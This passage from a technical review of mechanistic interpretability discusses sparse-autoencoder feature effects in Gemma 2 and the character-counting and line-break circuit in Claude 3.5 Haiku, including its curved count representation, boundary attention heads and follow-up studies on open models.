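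Absorption would affect agreement as it affects the spelling of "short". If a feature for the word "parents" absorbed the plural direction, it would replace the general plural feature in a graph for "The parents", and deleting the general feature would not remove the plural information for that word. Similarly, SHIFT could leave gender information in place if it removed a gender feature but kept another that had absorbed the gender direction, although the low gender accuracies suggest that little of this happened.

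### One direction, many effects

In the formula for an edge, the matrix A depends on the attention pattern, so it changes from prompt to prompt. A feature can therefore affect the output differently in different contexts, even though its decoder direction is fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this happens in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features.

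For each context in which a feature fires, they ran the rest of the model twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the same reconstruction without that feature. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect. They scaled the effects from up to 64 contexts to length one. If the average cosine between these effects was at least 0.8, the feature could count as a ray, meaning it pushes the output in one consistent direction. Otherwise they checked for other simple shapes, such as a line with effects in both directions or a subspace of up to eight dimensions.

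They chose the features in two ways. The features they call pointer-like fire on at least 90% of the prompts in a context-dependent task, such as repeating whatever word followed an earlier sequence. Value-like features help the model recall which country a city is in.

Removing nine of the pointer-like features together in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. But hardly any of the pointer-like features had a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues analysed 239 cases, counting a feature once for each task for which it was selected. Three were rays, three had effects within a low-dimensional subspace, 74 were diffuse and 159 fitted none of the categories.

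Grouping these features by activation would therefore misrepresent their effects. They fire together on nearly every prompt in a task, so a co-firing measure that accounts for their high firing rates might well group them. But a feature that helps copy a word must promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues examined features one at a time and did not regroup the dictionary by effect, so it is unknown which features would end up together.

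The value-like features had more structure, but rays were still rare.

| SAE | Features analysed | Rays | Few dimensions | Diffuse or no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% | 69.2% |

The difference between the two kinds of feature is hard to interpret because Hoang and colleagues selected them by different procedures and tested them on different prompts. The value-like label is also loose, since it covers 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is unlikely that so many are specifically about countries. The finding that rays are rare in both groups is more reliable, though it depends on a strict threshold and comes from one layer of one model.

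These results need not conflict with the agreement circuits, in which single features have clear effects, because the two methods measure different things. Hoang and colleagues compare changes across the whole vocabulary, while Marks and colleagues measure only the difference between two logits. A plural feature could raise the logit for "are" relative to "is" by the same amount in every prompt while its effects on all other words varied widely. That feature would be a dependable part of the agreement circuit but would still count as diffuse by Hoang and colleagues' measure.

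## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku: features, geometry and circuit together

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces a circuit and examines how its features are arranged, for one behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can predict where each line will end in text with a limited line width, which old emails and court rulings often have. Marks and colleagues traced their agreement circuits without examining how the features were arranged, and most of the geometric studies did not trace a circuit.

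Breaking lines at a consistent width is hard for the model because it receives tokens, and nothing in a token gives its length in characters. The model has to add up the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. It adapted to all of them and usually broke lines correctly from the third line on.

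### One line break as a graph

Their main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters, in which the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 52, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. The model should therefore start a new line, and it gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

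The width is not given in the prompt. The first line has 49 characters and would have had 53 with one more word, so a reader could infer only that the width is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such clues.

They began with an attribution graph for this prompt, using a crosscoder with 10 million features. It shows the computation in three stages:

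1. Features for the lengths of individual tokens feed features for the number of characters on the current line and for the width of earlier lines.
2. The count and width features together activate features for the number of characters remaining.
3. These combine with features for the expected next word to activate features that predict a newline.

Two count features are active on the word "called", one that fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another that fires between about 45 and 65. The feature with the most influence on the output comes late in the model and fires when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. The end-of-line feature fires whatever the next word is, so detecting that "aluminum" is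 too long requires both inputs. Other late features fire when the next word will just fit, and they make a newline less likely.

### Ten features on one curve

To find the other count features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every feature's activation at each character count. Ten features had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. Each fires over its own range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at a given count. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

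Each feature's activation falls as the next one's rises, which suggests a curve. To look for it, the team averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components contained 95% of the variance. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. Reconstructions from the ten features alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, this is mild dilution, because there are more features than dimensions and two or three features are active at a time.

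A good linear probe is poor evidence that a model stores a quantity on a line. Linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model represents the count on a curve. Regression works whenever the curve advances steadily along one direction, as a helix does along its axis, however it bends in the other dimensions.

The team also trained a classifier to pick the exact character count from 150 options. Its typical error was five characters, so the activations for 42 characters overlap with those for 40 or 45. This overlap makes gaps between the points less of a concern than on the weekday circle, where seven averages lie far apart. Still, Gupta and colleagues recommend explicitly testing whether other curves are continuous.

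The count features had very similar ranges across crosscoders of three sizes. This is evidence against the idea that a growing dictionary will tile a common manifold ever more finely. Some features did split. Three features all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at every line width, one fires more on wide lines, and one fires more near the end of the line.

### Why the curve ripples

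The average activations are similar for nearby counts, point in partly opposite directions for more distant counts, and are slightly similar again for counts even farther apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it corresponds to ripples in the curve. The probes and the decoder directions of the ten features show it too.

Ringing results from fitting many points into few dimensions. Suppose that, ideally, each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. With fewer, the best approximation keeps only the leading principal components, which leaves oscillations.

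The calculation is simplest for points spaced evenly around a circle, where the leading components are the slowest waves. If five components remain and each point should resemble only its closest neighbours, the cosine between two points at an angle θ from each other is about

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity between two points on the circle falls from 1 at 0° apart to 0 at 72° and about −0.25 at 105°, then rises to 0 at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Points on opposite sides of the circle are therefore slightly similar, although the ideal arrangement would make them perpendicular.

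Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that earlier work had found for colours, dates and years. The team concludes that rippled curves are the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable. The simulation shows that crowding points into few dimensions is enough to produce ripples, but not that this caused the ripples in Claude.

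Karkada and colleagues derive ripples from word statistics instead, and they name Claude's count curve among the cases they hope to explain. The two accounts share most of their mathematics, because both start from similarities that depend only on distance. But Karkada and colleagues' proofs concern vectors for words, and no word stands for being 42 characters into a line, so their theory would have to be extended to cover this case.

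### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the part of the activation in the count subspace to zero at one early layer, and compared this with zeroing a random subspace of the same size. Zeroing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and changed them little elsewhere. They note that a subspace found with PCA may also hold unrelated concepts in superposition, but think this is less likely here because the count is present on almost every token.

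They then changed the count on the last word of the example from 42 to another value c by swapping averages:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ_c is the average activation at count c. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, and changed the count on the previous word, "also", to keep the two counts consistent. On a line of 50 characters, "aluminum." fits if the count is 40 or less. Swapping only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

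The ablation adds evidence that Claude also needs the count subspace, because the model could not make up for its loss with information stored elsewhere. Engels and colleagues did not test whether their weekday plane was necessary.

### Rotating one curve onto another

The model must next compare the count of 42 with the width of 50. It represents the width on the newline tokens, with a separate family of features and a curve of its own. An attention head can compare the two because it decides how strongly to attend to an earlier token by taking a dot product:

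score = (Qx) · (Ky)

In the example, x is the activation on "called", y is the activation on the previous newline, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices.

Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe for each character count and one for each line width, then compared the probes' directions before and after applying an attention head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, each count's direction is most similar to that of the same width, but the highest cosine is only about 0.25. After the matrices of one head are applied, the highest cosine is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern. The team calls heads like the first one boundary heads, and they attend to the previous newline when the current line is almost full.

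A circle shows why a rotation can do this. Put count i at the angle iφ and width k at the angle kφ, and let the head rotate the counts forward by εφ. The score is then proportional to

cos((k − i − ε)φ)

This is highest when exactly ε characters remain. Only the difference between k and i matters, so one head can work at every line width.

Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, and most rippled curves have no linear map that slides them along themselves. The curves in the simulation generally lack one, so crowding alone does not explain why the rotation is possible. A curve made of sines and cosines has such a map, because each sine–cosine pair can rotate at its own rate. Claude's count curve is close to this form, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

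One boundary head isn't enough, because its output is ambiguous. The team's first example responds in nearly the same way when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The model therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset:

| Boundary head | Range of remaining characters over which its output varies most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

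Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in a plane, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that other heads must supply the curvature, and then found them. When they repeated their interventions on this plane, removing it had an effect mainly before newlines, and replacing the number of remaining characters changed the model's decision about "aluminum".

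### Why one dimension would not do

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a comparison like this is impossible if the count and the width are each represented by a single number. The dot product would then just multiply them, and no value of the product would mark the end of a line. For example, a count of 42 on a 50-character line would give 2,100 with 8 characters left, while a count of 60 on a 100-character line would give 6,000 with 40 left.

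This part of the argument is incomplete, because a model could also store a constant. The query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k) have the dot product i − k, which compares the two numbers. Some models do seem to compare numbers linearly. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct largely uses linear representations to compare two or three numbers, even though curved ones are present. But a linear comparison does not peak at a chosen distance from the end of the line, because i − k keeps rising as i increases.

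The stronger reason for a curve is that it makes high counts easier to tell apart. On a line from the origin, the vector for 150 characters must be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Before each layer reads an activation, the model rescales it to a standard size, which brings the high counts close together. Suppose each character adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and a twentieth as long. The first character turns the whole activation by about 2.9 degrees, but the 150th turns it by only 0.05 degrees. On a curve, the vectors for all the counts can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. The number of remaining characters covers a smaller range, so two dimensions are enough for it.

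### Does the next word fit?

About 90% of the way through the model's layers, the activation contains both numbers needed for the decision, the eight characters remaining and the ten that the next word needs. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for each number of remaining characters and each word length. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately.

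This arrangement makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. If we ignore the curvature, the activation contains 8u + 10v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors for the remaining characters and the word length. Its dot product with v − u is 10 − 8 = 2, and a positive result means that the line must break. If both numbers shared one direction, the activation would contain only their sum, 18. Ten remaining characters and a word that needs eight would give the same sum, even though that word fits.

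Gurnee and colleagues found the plane that best separates the averages and used it to classify places in real text. Given one place where the line ends and one where it doesn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some errors occur because the model cannot always predict the next word, and others because the classifier uses only three dimensions. They did not report an intervention on this arrangement, so it is the least tested part of the circuit. They expect the full decision to be more complex when the next word consists of several tokens.

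They did rule out one more general mechanism, in which the model would move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. When they removed the newlines from a prompt, the model's predictions changed more than this mechanism would allow.

The count is also useful after a line has ended. If a line stops eight characters short of the limit, the first word of the next line must have needed more than eight characters. The model has a family of features for how much space was left, which could help it predict that word. These features would look like ordinary newline features if we saw only the examples that activate them most strongly.

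### How attention builds the curve

The model counts characters starting from the lengths of individual tokens, which its embeddings represent. The average embeddings for each token length lie roughly on a circle with an extra ripple. Different features at layer 0 respond to short, medium and long tokens, but on some common tokens none of them fires. Gurnee and colleagues suspect absorption, meaning that features specific to those tokens represent their length instead.

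Attention then adds up the token lengths. Its effect on the count is about four times that of the MLPs, so the team studied only the attention heads. The simplest counter they describe is a single head that attends to the previous newline by default and moves a fixed share α of its attention to each token after the newline. If every token contributes a vector proportional to its length, the head's output grows with the number of characters. But the head has no attention left to move after 1/α tokens, and its output always lies on a straight line.

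Claude instead divides the work between several heads. Five in layer 0 matter most. Each attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. One of them, head 1, works as follows:

- For about the first four tokens, it attends to the newline. The line must still be short, so the head promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80.
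- Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line has at least about eight tokens. At roughly five characters each, this makes 40, which is the head's default estimate.
- It then corrects for length. If the recent tokens are short, it promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. If they are long, it does the reverse.
- While its attention is divided between the newline and other tokens, its output is a mixture of these estimates.

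Every head in layer 0 writes almost along a single line. Because the heads switch over at different points, their sum changes direction as the line of text fills up, which produces the curve. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 use this rough estimate and the token lengths to produce a more accurate one, and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

The model seems to measure line widths in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

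### Strings that disrupt the count

If this account is right, anything that draws the counting heads' attention away from the newline should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which appears in git diffs, a standard format for listing changes to code. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads split their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They compare this to visual illusions in which added arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

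They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline but left it as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these look like code, such as ">>" and "}}". The more a string diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to change the prediction.

The illusion also worked when the team directly asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Its answers suggest that it measured from the "@@" instead of from the start. The experiment is good evidence for the circuit because the team used the mechanism to predict a failure on text unlike the text they had studied to find it.

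### One object, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. In the feature description, the activations of the ten features give the count, and a boundary head is a table of weights between count features and width features. In the geometric description, the count is a position on the curve, which the boundary head rotates. Both descriptions are accurate, except for what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

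The feature description of the computation is true but needlessly complicated. A curve and an offset replace each boundary head's whole table of weights, much as one rotation can replace the many edges between two coplanar groups of features. Gurnee and colleagues call the feature description's extra complexity a complexity tax.

The geometric description also has drawbacks, because it took the researchers a lot of time and requires knowing which variable the curve represents. A character count is easy to compute for any text, but most concepts are harder to measure. For the parts of the circuit that deal with meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum", the team used only features.

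The order of the discoveries also matters for anyone who hopes to start with geometry. The researchers first tried probing and patching without the graph, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. They were looking for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of token position and line width. They also started with probes for a single direction, and did not expect the model to represent line width only on newline tokens.

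The attribution graph contained edges from features on the previous newline to features that predict the next one, which led the team to examine which pairs of features contributed most to the attention between these positions. The leading pair was a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50. Several count features were often active at once, so the team suspected a curve, and then used the curve to explain what the boundary heads were doing.

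Dozens of features seemed related to newlines, and their top examples did not reveal how their roles differed. Gurnee and colleagues could tell them apart only after running them on synthetic text with controlled line widths. They describe their work as proof that such an explanation can exist, not as a general recipe, and call for methods that find such curves automatically.

### Do other models count in the same way?

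In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in open models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. The table gives the results at the layer where the probe worked best. The last column is the share of the variance among average activations that three principal components explain.

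| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer | R² of the probe | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The models that represent the count well have smooth, ordered curves. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Sinii and Balagansky found SAE features that each fire over a limited range of counts, and the span of these features reproduced most of the curve. Automatic descriptions of the features often omitted their role in representing the count. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia 410M, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. They suspect that differences in the training text are responsible.

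The two Pythia models represent the count about equally well, but the larger one is right nearly twice as often. A model can therefore represent the count without using it well, as with GPT-2's circular representation of weekdays.

Probes on the open models work best at layer 3 or later, while in Claude the count is already accurate after layer 1. Three dimensions contain most of the variance in the open models, compared with six in Claude. The comparison is loose, though, because Sinii and Balagansky used the same width for every line. The number of remaining characters was therefore always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other. They also did not look for boundary heads or test the curve by intervention.

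Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the link between the curve and behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They added a small set of weights at an early layer and trained them, without using the model's predictions, to bring the average activation for each count closer to an ideal helix. On lines of up to 300 characters, this reduced the average error in placing a line break from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

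Improving the curve thus improved the line breaks, but Todd and colleagues could not reproduce the gain by copying only the improved geometry into the original model. This was especially clear in month arithmetic, where training Llama's base-10 number circles in the same way raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, but copying only the improved circles into the original model gave 37%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so training on the geometry must also have changed other parts of the activations that affect the answer.

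Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether other ordered quantities have similar curves. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, they counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between the averages for each value.

| Quantity | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Nesting depth of brackets | 1 |
| Column in a table | 1 |
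| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 4–5, in no clear order |

Bassi and Tomar suggest that models represent a quantity along a simple curve when the token itself reveals its value. This is doubtful for brackets, since a closing bracket looks the same at every depth. A single component explaining most of the variance is also weak evidence for a bracket curve. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands apart, so one component would explain most of the variance even if the other depths were in no order. Bassi and Tomar's probes for bracket depth were right on only 53% to 57% of new tokens.

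They also searched for heads that twist these curves, and the results differed greatly across models. For indentation, the highest twist score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between the averages. A pure rotation leaves those distances unchanged and would score zero, so a low score does not rule out the kind of rotation found in Claude. The score also leaves out the key matrix, although Claude's boundary heads work by aligning queries with keys.

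Bassi and Tomar also replaced each activation's values in the three leading dimensions with those from a token that had a different count. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced their probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while doing the same in random dimensions had no effect. They tested only the probe and not the model's predictions, so we don't yet know whether these models use the curves to indent code or fill in tables.
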